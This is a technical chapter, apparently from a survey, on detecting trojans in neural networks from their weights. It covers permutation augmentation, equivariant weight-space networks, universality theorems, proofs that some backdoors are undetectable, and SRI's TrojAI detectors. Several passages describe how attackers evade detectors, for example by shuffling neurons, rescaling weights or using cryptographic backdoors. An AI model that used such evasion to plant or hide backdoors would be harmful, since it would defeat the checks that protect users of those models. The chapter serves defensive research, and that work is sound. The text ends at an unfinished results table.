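Permutation augmentation adds reordered copies of each labelled model to the training set, under the same label. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_M and bias vectors b₁ to b_M, a copy has

W′ₘ = PₘWₘPₘ₋₁ᵀ and b′ₘ = Pₘbₘ

where Pₘ is a random permutation matrix for layer m. This extends the two-matrix rule from the first section to networks of any depth. P₀ and P_M are identity matrices, so the inputs and outputs stay in place. In a convolutional network, the same procedure reorders channels.

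A designer can make a fixed number of permuted copies of each network in advance or draw a new permutation each time the meta-model processes a network. Dordevic compared these options on the missing-digit task, using either 500 or 5,000 original networks. With 500 networks and no copies, the meta-model overfitted badly, and permuted copies reduced the problem. But 5,000 separately trained networks helped more than 500 networks expanded to the same total with copies, probably because a copy only rearranges a solution already in the training set. In trojan detection, likewise, permuted copies add no new triggers to the reference population, but shuffling a network takes far less computation than training one.

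### Atkinson's 60,000 SqueezeNets

The largest gain from permuted copies comes from a task other than trojan detection. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) started with SqueezeNet 1.1, an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters, pretrained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. Atkinson replaced about the last 400,000 weights with random numbers and retrained 60,000 copies, each to distinguish one randomly chosen category from the other 999. Each category had about 60 copies. The meta-model had to predict a copy's chosen category from its retrained weights.

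Without augmentation, the meta-model quickly overfitted. The correct category was among its ten highest-ranked answers for 47% of the validation networks, compared with 1% for guessing. Accuracy kept improving as Atkinson added permuted copies, up to 400 for each original network. With 400 copies, the correct category was in the top ten for 86.2% of the validation networks and ranked first for 71.3%.

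These networks combine the two cases that Huster and colleagues compared. The earlier layers were identical in every network, so the retrained part received its inputs in a fixed order. The neurons inside the retrained part started from random weights and had no common order, so permuted copies should help most there.

The result also shows that augmentation works better than the number of possible orders would suggest. A single layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ orders, so 400 copies cover essentially none of them. The meta-model must have learned something about reordering that carried over to orders it had never seen.

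Atkinson next tested what the meta-model relied on by permuting neurons without making the matching change to their weights. This breaks the network's function but leaves each layer with the same set of weights. A meta-model that used only layer-wide statistics would do as well on the broken networks, as would any classifier on sorted weights, while one that responded only to the function should drop to chance. With one layer permuted, accuracy fell but stayed far above chance, and it kept falling as Atkinson permuted more layers. The meta-model apparently relied partly on layer-wide statistics and partly on how the weights fit together.

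However, a meta-model that was still sensitive to neuron order could also lose accuracy on this test. Testing the meta-model on consistently permuted versions of the same networks would distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters for a trojan detector because layer-wide statistics can reflect the training recipe as well as the trojan.

Atkinson also tested the meta-model on networks trained to recognise two categories instead of one. The meta-model's top ten answers included at least one of the two categories for 56% of the networks, but both for only 8.1%. Guessing would give 2% and almost zero, respectively. The meta-model had therefore learned something general about how these weights represent categories, but training on permuted copies of one-category networks did not prepare it well for two-category networks.

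### The price of approximate invariance

Augmentation needs no special layers, so the same meta-model can handle a new architecture once the designer knows which changes to the weights preserve a network's function. These changes could include the continuous symmetries of attention heads as well as permutations. By contrast, Atkinson writes, graph-based equivariant networks tend to be slow and use a lot of memory, while equivariant layers that share weights are more efficient but need careful design for each new architecture.

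Leaving symmetry out of the architecture makes training more demanding. Augmentation with 400 copies of each network turns Atkinson's 60,000 networks into 24 million training examples. In another of Atkinson's experiments, which used no augmentation, a meta-model needed more than 100,000 recurrent networks, each with only 5,000 parameters, to tell two simple text patterns apart reliably. TrojAI's rounds offered at most a few thousand models, and sometimes only a dozen.

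Model size is a further obstacle. Atkinson's meta-model flattens each of the seven retrained matrices and maps it to a vector of 1,024 numbers. For 400,000 weights, these maps alone need about 410 million parameters, roughly the size Atkinson gives for the whole meta-model. The same design would need about 90 billion parameters for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, which has 88 million weights. Dordevic's shared linear layer avoids this growth, but chunks of 64 weights would turn ViT-B/32 into a sequence of almost 1.4 million tokens. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) presents a method for learning general-purpose representations of larger networks with varying architectures. *Meta-Models* (2024) applies a meta-model to a language model's internal activations instead of its weights.

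Even after long training, the invariance is only approximate, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the detector, shuffles a trojaned model in 1,000 ways and releases the version with the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed across orders, that version will typically score more than three standard deviations below the average. An exactly invariant detector gives all 1,000 versions the same score.

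A defender can counter this by shuffling the suspect model at random before scoring it, so that the attacker's chosen order has no influence on the order the detector receives. The score still varies between shuffles. Averaging over 100 shuffles reduces that variation tenfold but takes 100 times as much compute. Averaging over every possible order would make the score exactly invariant, but this is feasible only for very small networks.

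For fine-tuned transformers, training on permuted copies also teaches a meta-model to ignore the shared neuron order that Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier exploited, a drawback that more computation can't fix.

### Augmented and equivariant networks compared

In the comparison described earlier, Navon and colleagues found that an equivariant network did better than one trained on permuted copies. Dordevic knew of that result but chose augmentation because the equivariant design handled only multilayer perceptrons and the thesis needed a method that would generalise to other architectures.

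*Text2Weight* (2025) tests a compromise. It trains a network that generates other networks' weights, and adds a penalty whenever permuting the input fails to permute the output in the same way:

L = E‖ε(gθ) − gε(θ)‖²

Here ε is the generating network, θ the weights it receives, g a random permutation, and E the average over permutations. The penalty worked better than permuted copies alone. A similar penalty could discourage a trojan detector from scoring a model and its permuted copy differently. The detector would still not be exactly invariant, since a penalty only discourages such differences.

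However, a network with built-in symmetry may still need augmentation. *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2024) studied equivariant networks that classify implicit neural representations, which are small networks that each store one image or 3D shape, for example by mapping a pixel's coordinates to its colour. The classifiers overfitted severely even though they were already invariant to permutation. The study left out permuted copies because they add nothing to the training of an invariant classifier.

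They therefore tried other kinds of augmentation. One flips the signs of a layer's weights and biases and of the next layer's weights, which leaves the function unchanged in a network with sine activations because sin(−z) = −sin(z). Another, MixUp, averages the weights and labels of two networks, here after aligning their neurons. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of Navon and colleagues' equivariant network.

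| Training data | 3D shapes (ModelNet40) | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network per object | 16.2 | 68.3 | 39.4 |
| Same, with sign flips | 20.1 | 71.4 | 31.0 |
| Same, with aligned MixUp | 27.4 | 75.7 | 42.8 |
| Several networks per object, no augmentation | 30.3 | 76.0 | 40.6 |

The last row uses ten separately trained networks for each shape or clothing image and five for each photograph. MixUp achieved most of the same improvement on the first two datasets, and more on the third, without training any extra networks. The sign flips preserve the function exactly and helped on two datasets, but they lowered performance on CIFAR-10 by eight percentage points, so a valid symmetry can still make a poor augmentation. In trojan detection, it is unclear how to label a MixUp average of a clean and a trojaned model, because the average may not have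 a working trojan.

One result counts against equivariant designs. In *End to End Implicit Neural Representations for Classification* (2025), a plain transformer with no built-in symmetry raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 representations from 38.8% to 59.6% without augmentation, but only from 63.4% to 64.7% with it. The gain doesn't come from the transformer alone, because the stored networks shared a starting point that the training procedure had optimised for classification. A defender can't choose the starting point of a suspect model, although models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model do share a starting point.

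None of these comparisons involved trojans, and the inspected networks were mostly small perceptrons or convolutional networks. A meta-model can also combine attention with symmetry. *Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) builds permutation equivariance into the attention layers, and the resulting meta-models matched or exceeded earlier weight-space methods on perceptrons and convolutional networks.

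## Neural functional networks for multilayer perceptrons

Equivariant layers make a meta-classifier exactly invariant to neuron order, while training on permuted copies makes it only approximately invariant. In early 2023, two groups developed such layers for multilayer perceptrons. Navon and colleagues called their design Deep Weight Space networks, and Zhou and colleagues called theirs neural functional networks. The two kinds of layer are mathematically equivalent if only the hidden neurons can be permuted. Later work extended them to attention and to other architectures.

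### Four coefficients in place of trillions

The simplest case is a single weight matrix W whose rows and columns both have no fixed order, such as the matrix between two hidden layers. An ordinary linear layer computes each output entry as a weighted sum of all the input entries:

Y(n, m) = Σ θ(n, m; n′, m′) W(n′, m′)

The sum runs over all rows n′ and columns m′, with a separate coefficient θ for each pair of output and input entries. Each feed-forward matrix in BERT-base is 768 by 3,072, so it has 2,359,296 entries. A dense layer for one of these matrices would need the square of that number, about 5.6 trillion coefficients.

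Equivariance removes nearly all of this freedom. If row n moves to position π(n) and column m to position σ(m), the output must move in the same way. This requires

θ(π(n), σ(m); π(n′), σ(m′)) = θ(n, m; n′, m′)

for all permutations π and σ. A permutation can move any two different rows to the positions of any other two, but it cannot turn two different rows into one. The coefficient can therefore depend only on whether the two entries share a row and whether they share a column, which leaves four possible values.

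| Position of the input entry relative to the output entry | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Same row, same column | w₁ |
| Same row, different column | w₂ |
| Different row, same column | w₃ |
| Different row, different column | w₄ |

Grouping the terms gives an equivalent and more convenient form:

Y(n, m) = a · W(n, m) + b · (mean of row n) + c · (mean of column m) + d · (mean of all entries)

Here a equals w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄, because the row, column and overall means also include the entry itself. Hartford, Graham and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Models of Interactions Across Sets*, derived this layer for tables such as film ratings, where rows are users, columns are films and neither has a natural order. They proved that every equivariant linear layer has this form, apart from an added constant. The same four coefficients work for a matrix of any size.

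The first-layer matrix of the two-neuron network from the first section has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). Its row means are 1.5 and 1, its column means are 2 and 0.5, and its overall mean is 1.25. With a = 1, b = 2, c = 2 and d = −4, the top left output is 1 + 3 + 4 − 5 = 3. The table gives the full output for this matrix and for three rearrangements of it.

| Arrangement | Input rows | Output rows |
|---|---|---|
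| Original | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (3, 1), (4, −3) |
| Rows swapped | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (4, −3), (3, 1) |
| Rows and columns swapped | (−1, 3), (2, 1) | (−3, 4), (1, 3) |
| Only the two top entries swapped | (2, 1), (3, −1) | (5, −1), (5, −4) |

Swapping whole rows or columns only reorders the outputs. Swapping two entries within one row changes the output values, as it should, because such a swap generally changes what the network computes.

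One such layer isn't enough, because summing its output directly would always give a fixed multiple of the sum of the weights. The designs therefore apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to each entry between layers. Applying the same function to every entry preserves equivariance.

The two matrices that sorting could not distinguish show the effect. The first has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Suppose the layer replaces each entry with its row mean and subtracts 0.5. The first matrix becomes four zeros, while the second becomes 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. After ReLU, the entries sum to 0 for the first matrix and 1 for the second, so the detector can distinguish them.

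### Neurons shared by adjacent layers

Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer rearranges the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next in the same way. A detector that applied the four-coefficient layer to each matrix separately could not distinguish adjacent matrices whose row and column orders match from those whose orders don't.

Both groups therefore added terms for the neighbouring layers. Let Wᵢ(j, k) be the weight from neuron k in layer i − 1 to neuron j in layer i. Leaving out biases, the layer by Zhou and colleagues computes

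H(j, k) = a · Wᵢ(j, k) + b · (mean of row j of Wᵢ) + c · (mean of column k of Wᵢ) + e · (mean of column j of Wᵢ₊₁) + f · (mean of row k of Wᵢ₋₁) + Σₛ dₛ · (mean of Wₛ)

The terms with e and f bring in the outgoing weights of neuron j and the incoming weights of neuron k. The final sum runs over all the matrices in the network, so information can also pass between distant layers. Each layer i has its own set of coefficients.

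In the two-neuron network, each hidden neuron has a single outgoing weight. Setting a = e = 1 and the other coefficients to zero adds that weight to each of the neuron's incoming weights.

| | Original | Both layers swapped | Only the first layer swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer rows | (1, 2), (3, −1) | (3, −1), (1, 2) | (3, −1), (1, 2) |
| Second-layer weights | 4, −2 | −2, 4 | 4, −2 |
| Layer output | (5, 6), (1, −3) | (1, −3), (5, 6) | (7, 3), (−1, 0) |
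| Sum after ReLU | 12 | 12 | 10 |

The first two networks, which compute the same function, get the same score, and the faulty third network gets a different one.

Navon and colleagues characterised all the linear layers with this symmetry. They split the dense map into blocks, one for each pair of weight or bias arrays, and showed that summing, copying and small fully connected maps suffice to build every block. They proved that this construction covers all such layers by counting the independent parameters in each block and comparing the total with the dimension of the space of equivariant maps.

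Inputs and outputs need separate treatment, because each pixel or image class has a fixed place. An exact design gives each one its own coefficients, so the number of coefficients grows with the square of the number of inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues also tried a smaller design that treats inputs and outputs as interchangeable, like hidden neurons, but adds a position code to each so that the detector can still tell them apart. On networks that stored CIFAR-10 photographs, this version used 35% as many parameters as the exact one and did at least as well. Treating the output classes alike might help in trojan detection, since a trojan that redirects inputs to class 3 works much like one that redirects them to class 7.

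In practice, the detector represents each weight by several numbers, called channels, and each coefficient becomes a small matrix that mixes them. Convolutional filters fit the same scheme because the designer can store a filter's values as extra channels. The detector has few parameters, but its intermediate results are large. With 64 channels, a single layer applied to a vision transformer with 88 million weights would produce 5.6 billion numbers. Zhou and colleagues named the size of intermediate results as an obstacle to handling very large networks and left transformers to future work.

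### Attention in place of means

A mean gives every weight in a row the same influence. *Neural Functional Transformers* replaces the means with attention, in which the influence of one group of weights on another depends on how well they match.

To update row j of Wᵢ, the layer compares it with all the rows of Wᵢ and all the columns of Wᵢ₋₁. These vectors have one entry for each neuron in layer i − 1, so reordering those neurons reorders the entries of every vector in the same way and leaves their dot products unchanged. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, −1) is 1, and swapping the two entries within each vector leaves it at 1. Swapping only the first vector's entries changes it to 5. The layer also compares the columns of Wᵢ with each other and with the rows of Wᵢ₊₁ in the same way.

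Applying ordinary attention to the individual weights instead would give a layer that is equivariant to any shuffle of them, including shuffles that change what the network computes. The paper calls these false symmetries and proves that its own layer, which adds a code marking each matrix's place in the network, is equivariant only to true symmetries.

In an experiment on recognising handwritten digits stored as network weights, the full layer reached 98.5% accuracy. This layer combines the row and column comparisons with a global term that exchanges information among all the matrices. The row and column comparisons alone reached 97.6%, while the global term alone reached only 37.4%.

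Attention requires a lot of computation for wide networks because the number of operations grows with the cube of the layer width. At a width of 3,072, attention takes about 29 billion operations per layer and channel, whereas averaging takes about 9 million. The paper also reports that large versions were difficult to train stably.

### Two experiments from 2023

The main test in these early papers used implicit neural representations, small networks that each store one image. Navon and colleagues trained one for each image, each from a different random seed, and tested how well several classifiers could recognise the image from the weights, a task on which guessing would give 10% accuracy. The digit networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and 1,185 parameters each.

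| Classifier | Handwritten digits (MNIST), accuracy in % | Clothing (Fashion MNIST), accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 17.6 | 19.9 |
| Flattened weights, trained on permuted copies | 29.3 | 22.8 |
| Flattened weights, after alignment | 59.0 | 47.8 |
| Transformer on rows of weights | 26.6 | 27.0 |
| Deep Weight Space network | 85.7 | 67.1 |

Alignment helped much more than permuted copies here. On their own set of digit networks, Zhou and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for flattened weights and 21.0% with permuted copies. Their flattened-weight classifiers also had low accuracy on the training networks, even when they had as many parameters as the equivariant ones, so overfitting can't explain the whole gap.

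Attention alone did not improve results on this task. A Neural Functional Transformer trained directly as a classifier scored 89.9% on the digits. The 98.5% came from a two-stage method in which the transformer first learned to compress each network into a form from which a decoder could reconstruct the image. On networks that stored CIFAR-10 photographs, that method scored 63.4%, while the best earlier result was 46.6%.

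The other experiment is closer to trojan detection, because the inspected networks were image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues used the Small CNN Zoo, a public collection of thousands of small convolutional networks trained with different settings, and predicted each network's test accuracy from its weights. They scored the predictions with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 on average for a random one. The baseline was a predictor trained on simple statistics of each layer's weights.

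| Predictor | Networks for CIFAR-10, τ | Networks for house numbers (SVHN), τ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 0.915 | 0.843 |
| Equivariant, inputs and outputs interchangeable | 0.922 | 0.856 |
| Equivariant, inputs and outputs fixed | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| *Neural Functional Transformers* | 0.926 | 0.858 |

If there are no ties, τ = 0.934 means the predictor orders 96.7% of network pairs correctly, and 0.915 means 95.8%. The statistics were therefore nearly as good on the CIFAR-10 networks. The larger gain on the house-number networks appeared only with the version that gives inputs and outputs fixed places, so hidden-neuron symmetry alone probably doesn't explain it. Simple statistics should also be a baseline in trojan detection, since they take far less compute.

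An equivariant network can also output a correction for every weight instead of a single label for the model. Navon and colleagues trained one to adapt image classifiers to corrupted photographs, which raised the classifiers' average accuracy from 60.9% to 71.4%. The best flattened-weight method, which used alignment, reached 67.7%. In principle, the same approach could remove a trojan from a model, but they did not test this.

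### What these networks can represent

Dayan and colleagues compared network designs that take the weights of multilayer perceptrons as input. They proved that Deep Weight Space networks, neural functional networks and the main graph-based designs can all approximate the same functions of the weights, by showing that each design can imitate another's layers. Neural Functional Transformers differ for some special weights, but match the other designs if the biases within each hidden layer are all distinct.

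The approximation result from the first section shows that these designs can approximate, to any desired accuracy, any continuous quantity that depends only on the function the inspected network computes, provided the weights lie in a closed and bounded set. The proof builds on a result by Navon and colleagues, who showed that their network can simulate the inspected network on a given input. If two networks compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, so a detector that simulates both on that input can tell them apart. A general approximation theorem then extends the result from pairs of networks to continuous quantities.

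Other quantities, such as the size of the weights or the rank of a matrix, don't depend on neuron order but do depend on more than the function the network computes. Universality can fail for these quantities. Dayan and colleagues showed this with two networks that each have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. All first- and last-layer weights are 1 and all biases are 0, so the networks differ only in the middle matrix.

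| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Row 4 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Rank | 3 | 2 |
| Function | 8 · ReLU(x) | 8 · ReLU(x) |

Every row and every column contains two ones, so all the means are equal. Further layers don't help, since they start from the same values. Every detector of this kind must therefore give the two networks the same score, even though no reordering of neurons turns one into the other, because their weight matrices have different ranks.

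The two networks compute the same function. This follows from the theorem for function properties, by which a permutation-equivariant design can always separate networks that compute different functions. The design's limits can prevent it from detecting a trace that an attack left in the weights, such as a change in rank, but not a difference in behaviour.

The limitation disappears if no two neurons in a hidden layer have the same bias, because a detector can then sort the neurons by bias and treat the result as an ordinary vector. Dayan and colleagues proved that the designs can approximate this procedure, and therefore any continuous quantity that does not depend on neuron order.

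They also checked how often the condition holds in 60,000 small networks that store handwritten digits. All of them had distinct biases at full precision, and 98% still did after rounding the biases to 16 bits. The share fell to 73% at 12 bits and below 1% at 8 bits. Allowing the norms of a neuron's incoming weights as alternative labels raised the 8-bit share to about 80%.

These networks had only 32 neurons per hidden layer. A layer with 3,072 neurons must have tied biases at 8 bits, which allow 256 values. Even if 16-bit biases were uniformly distributed over all 65,536 values, about 72 pairs would coincide. Some transformers have no biases, so labels based on weight norms are more practical for them. Dayan and colleagues use such norms for the attention layers when they extend the theorem to transformer weights.

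### What kind of property a trojan is

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a trojan by comparing two functions. For a small number ε, a function g is a trojaned version of f with trigger t if

P(g(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε and g(t) ≠ f(t)

where x is a random ordinary input. The two functions almost always agree, but they differ on the trigger. Since the definition mentions only functions, the order of neurons and other details of storage are irrelevant.

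However, the definition depends on the original function f, and it is symmetric. If two loan-approval models differ on a single applicant, each is a trojaned version of the other, and the bank's intended model can't be identified from the functions alone. Christiano and colleagues break the symmetry by fixing f before drawing the trigger at random. Someone inspecting a finished model has to rely instead on its intended behaviour, such as reading traffic signs correctly. Once that behaviour is fixed, "contains a trojan" is a property of the function, and the universality theorem applies without any condition on the biases.

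The labels in a reference population record whether the testers planted a trojan. A meta-classifier can predict these labels from side effects of the attack, such as unusually large weights, which need not be properties of the function the network computes. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the weight norms but not the function. An attacker could use such rescaling to disguise a side effect without weakening the trojan. Rescaling would not affect a meta-classifier that relied only on the function, but permutation equivariance does not make training favor such a meta-classifier.

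Among fine-tuned copies of one model, the label may also depend on which neurons changed. Huster and colleagues' unsorted classifier exploited this, but no permutation-invariant detector can do so directly from the weights.

A yes-or-no label also violates the theorem's continuity requirement. The label must jump from 0 to 1 somewhere on the straight line from a clean model's weights to a trojaned model's. A weight-space network's score changes continuously along that line, so it can't be close to 0 just before the jump and close to 1 just after it.

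Leaving out borderline models solves this problem. Suppose the clean models form one closed and bounded set of weights, the trojaned models form another, and no function occurs in both. Let C and T be the corresponding sets of functions, and measure the distance between two functions by their largest difference over all allowed inputs. The score

s(f) = dist(f, C) / (dist(f, C) + dist(f, T))

is then continuous, with the value 0 for every clean model and 1 for every trojaned one. A detector that approximates s to within 0.4 classifies all of them correctly with a threshold of 0.5. A rare trigger is no obstacle, because the distance uses the largest difference and not the average, but the allowed inputs must include some that contain the trigger. Any finite reference population meets these conditions if no clean model in it computes the same function as a trojaned one. The theorem gives no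 guarantee for models in the gap, for instance one whose trigger works only half the time.

### Why universality does not make a detector

The theorem shows that a suitable detector exists, but not how to find it. In the proof, the network that separates two models contains an input on which their outputs differ. For a clean model and its trojaned version, this could be an input containing the trigger. A defender doesn't know that input, and finding it may be the hardest part of the problem. The theorem also doesn't limit the detector's size.

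Universality also does not determine how many labelled models a detector needs. If all the models in a reference population compute different functions, a universal architecture can fit any labels for them, even random ones. A perfect score on the training models is therefore no evidence that the detector has learned to recognise trojans. Dayan and colleagues leave training and generalisation to future work.

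The 2023 experiments show that results can depend heavily on training. When Zhou and colleagues tested a Deep Weight Space network on their own digit networks, it scored 74.4%, compared with 92.5% for their version with fixed inputs and outputs. The layers in the two designs are mathematically equivalent, so the gap must come from other choices, such as the initial parameters or the number of channels. Navon and colleagues had found their networks hard to train on some tasks and suspected poor initial parameters. The digit experiments also used tens of thousands of example networks for training, far more than any TrojAI round supplied.

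Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, build on a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. They prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can detect certain trojans, even with full access to a model's architecture and weights. On models with these trojans, no polynomial-time detector can have an AUC noticeably above 0.5, whatever its symmetries and however many examples it is trained on. This doesn't contradict universality, because the detector that the universality theorem shows to exist may be far too large to build or run.

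*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved a stronger result for a restricted class of deep feedforward networks. Honest and backdoored models in this class are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to distinguish them. However, the backdoor lets the attacker find pairs of very different inputs with almost identical outputs, rather than trigger a chosen output. Honestly trained networks in this class also contain such pairs, and the attacker's advantage is knowing how to find them.

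These results apply to specially constructed models, so they don't imply that trojans from ordinary data poisoning are hard to find. Detectors found many such trojans in TrojAI. Because undetectable trojans exist, Christiano and colleagues study a different task, in which the defender receives one input at a time and decides whether it activates a trojan. The defender can do this whenever the intended function can be learned efficiently from examples, since a learned copy can predict the correct output for a suspicious input. Under cryptographic assumptions, though, even this defence fails for some efficiently computable functions.

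## SRI's permutation-symmetric detectors in TrojAI

The equivariant networks of 2023 were trained to recognise stored images and predict accuracy, not to find trojans. SRI International, a research institute that competed in TrojAI, ran the most direct test of such networks as trojan detectors. It trained symmetric networks on the programme's clean and trojaned models and submitted detectors in six rounds. The results, reported by Reese and colleagues, were mostly disappointing, with simpler methods usually scoring higher. SRI ran the detector that reads raw weights in only one round, on small malware classifiers.

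### Shuffling neurons to evade detection

SRI designed its detectors to work against an attacker who supplies the finished model and can store its neurons in any order. Shuffling the neurons requires no data or retraining, and a customer won't notice it when testing the model. But a detector that learned to look for trojans at particular positions will then read the wrong weights.

The trick is mainly useful on fine-tuned copies of a public model, since models trained from scratch have no common neuron order. But shuffling a fine-tuned copy is also conspicuous, because it moves the weights much further from the original than fine-tuning alone does. A defender who has the original could treat that distance as a warning sign.

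Singular values, which don't depend on the order of rows and columns, were already popular features in weight analysis. Reese and colleagues often call them eigenvalues, but eigenvalues can change when rows or columns are reordered. Swapping the rows of the 2 × 2 identity matrix changes its eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1, while both singular values remain 1. SRI wanted a network that could learn other features with the same invariance as singular values. DeepSets, a standard network for unordered lists, handles one unordered axis, but a weight matrix has two. A provably universal design also existed, but it needed too much computation for realistic weight matrices.

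### From 13 coefficients to four

SRI derived its layers from Taylor series, which write a function as a constant plus first-order terms, second-order terms and so on. For three inputs, the series up to second order is

f(x) = a + Σᵢ bᵢxᵢ + Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

It has one constant, three first-order coefficients and nine second-order ones, which makes 13. (Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, three of the nine are redundant, but counting them separately makes the argument easier to follow.)

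Suppose that reordering the inputs must not change the result. A function has only one Taylor series, so reordering the inputs must also leave each coefficient unchanged. Swapping the first two inputs exchanges b₁ and b₂, so they must be equal. The same holds for every other pair, which leaves one first-order coefficient, b. The second-order coefficients form a 3 × 3 table. Permutations can move any diagonal entry to any other diagonal position, and any off-diagonal entry to any other off-diagonal position, but they can't move an entry between the two groups. This leaves one value c₀ for the squares and one value c₁ for the products of different inputs. With a and b, that makes four coefficients.

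The sum of all products xᵢxⱼ is the square of the sum, so the function simplifies to

f(x) = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)²

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 2 and c₁ = 1, this gives 6 + 14 + 36 = 56, regardless of the order of the inputs. The symmetry removes more coefficients as the number of inputs grows. For a thousand inputs, it reduces the number of coefficients from 1,001,001 to four. It also reduces the computation from a million products to a thousand squares and two sums.

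The same reasoning works for higher orders and for matrices, although the equations become tedious. A computer can solve them numerically, because the free coefficients correspond to the null space of a system of linear equations.

### Why a third-order product

For a matrix X whose rows and columns can both be reordered, the first-order terms are the entry itself and the row, column and overall means. These make up the four-coefficient layer of the previous section. Multiplying entries together gives more options. The one that matters most here is

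Yᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ XᵢₖXₗₖXₗⱼ

or, in matrix notation, Y = XXᵀX. The product XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows, so it records how similar the rows are to each other. It has one row and one column for each row of X, which is the wrong shape for the output of an equivariant layer. Multiplying by X again restores the original shape, and this is why the first useful matrix product is of third order.

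Singular value decomposition writes X as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values. Substituting this into XXᵀX gives UΣ³Vᵀ, which keeps the directions and cubes each singular value. Multiplying XXᵀX by X entry by entry and summing the entries gives the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. Further layers can compute sums of higher powers, and enough such sums determine all the singular values.

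Dayan and colleagues showed that row and column means can't always distinguish matrices of different rank. They gave two 4 × 4 matrices of different rank for which every detector built from these means gives the same output, while the third-order product distinguishes them.

| | Matrix of network A | Matrix of network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of every row and column | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entries | Eight 0s, eight 1s | Eight 0s, eight 1s |
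| First row of X | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| First row of XXᵀX | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 0, 0 |
| Sum of X times XXᵀX, entry by entry | 24 | 32 |
| Singular values | 2, √2, √2, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 |

Networks A and B compute the same function, so the extra power here helps detect only a pattern in the weights, like one a low-rank attack might leave.

SRI's network computes richer features of each weight matrix than the previous section's neural functionals with linear layers, which combine weights only through sums and means. However, it does not link one matrix to the next, while neural functionals account for the neurons that adjacent layers share.

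### The einsum layer

SRI named its design after einsum, a programming notation for specifying sums of products by their index letters. Each layer applies a linear map that mixes the channels, a pooling step that combines different positions in the matrix, and a second linear map that mixes the channels again.

In SRI's example code, the first linear map produces 128 channels, in eight groups of 16. The pooling step uses them as follows:

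- One group passes through unchanged.
- One group becomes row means, and another becomes column means.
- Two groups multiply each other entry by entry.
- The last three groups supply the three factors of the third-order product.

This gives five groups, or 80 channels, which the second linear map reduces to 64. The network stacks several such layers, with a nonlinear function between them and shortcut connections that make training easier. It then averages over rows and columns to make the output invariant.

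With H channels, each second-order term could have H³ coefficients, or 262,144 for 64 channels. To reduce the number of parameters, SRI replaced these coefficient tables with low-rank factors and moved the factors into the linear maps on either side of the pooling step.

High-order products can become very large, so the code subtracts the mean from some of the factors and rescales them, but SRI said that training stability needed more work. SRI's list of operations for matrices includes two fifth-order products, which the example code leaves out, and SRI had no algorithm for finding the smallest sufficient list. The order of multiplication also affects the amount of computation. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, summing over all four indices at once takes on the order of 10¹² steps per channel, while multiplying two matrices at a time takes about 2 × 10⁹.

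### Histograms and raw matrices

SRI built two weight detectors. For each layer of the suspect model, the first computes 100-bin histograms of the weights and of the singular values, and passes them to a symmetric network. The histograms don't depend on the order of the neurons, so the only symmetry left for the network to handle is the order of the layers. SRI could use this detector on almost any architecture, because a layer of any size gives histograms of the same length.

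A weight histogram discards nearly as much as sorting does. The two matrices in the table above would have identical weight histograms but different singular-value histograms. A weight histogram is also coarse. If a trojan moves 500 weights in a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix into other bins, no bin changes by more than 0.05% of the matrix's weights.

The second detector applies an einsum network to the raw matrices of fully connected layers. It replaces the histograms with learned features, and it is more similar to the weight-space networks in the previous section than the first detector is.

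Both detectors ignore the order of the layers. This is not a true symmetry, since exchanging two layers generally changes what the model computes. SRI did this to help its detectors generalise to unfamiliar architectures, reasoning that a trojan in one part of a network often produces trojaned behaviour in the whole. But without information about which layers are adjacent, the detectors can't use the neurons those layers share, so they can't check whether the columns of one matrix are in the right order for the rows of another.

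### Results by round

SRI's results are listed by round name, while most of its competitors' results are listed by round number. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists the rounds in order, starting with round 0, so *cyber-pdf-dec2022* is Round 12 and *rl-lavaworld-jul2023* is Round 14. SRI's "object-detection-aug2022" is evidently Round 10, which NIST calls *object-detection-jul2022*.

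The table compares SRI's AUCs with those of two simpler methods: the unsorted version of Huster and colleagues' linear classifier, and the summary-statistics detector mentioned earlier, from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley. A dash means no comparable score is available.

| Round | Models inspected | SRI, weights | SRI, gradients | ICSI, weight statistics | Linear classifier |
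|---|---|---|---|---|---|
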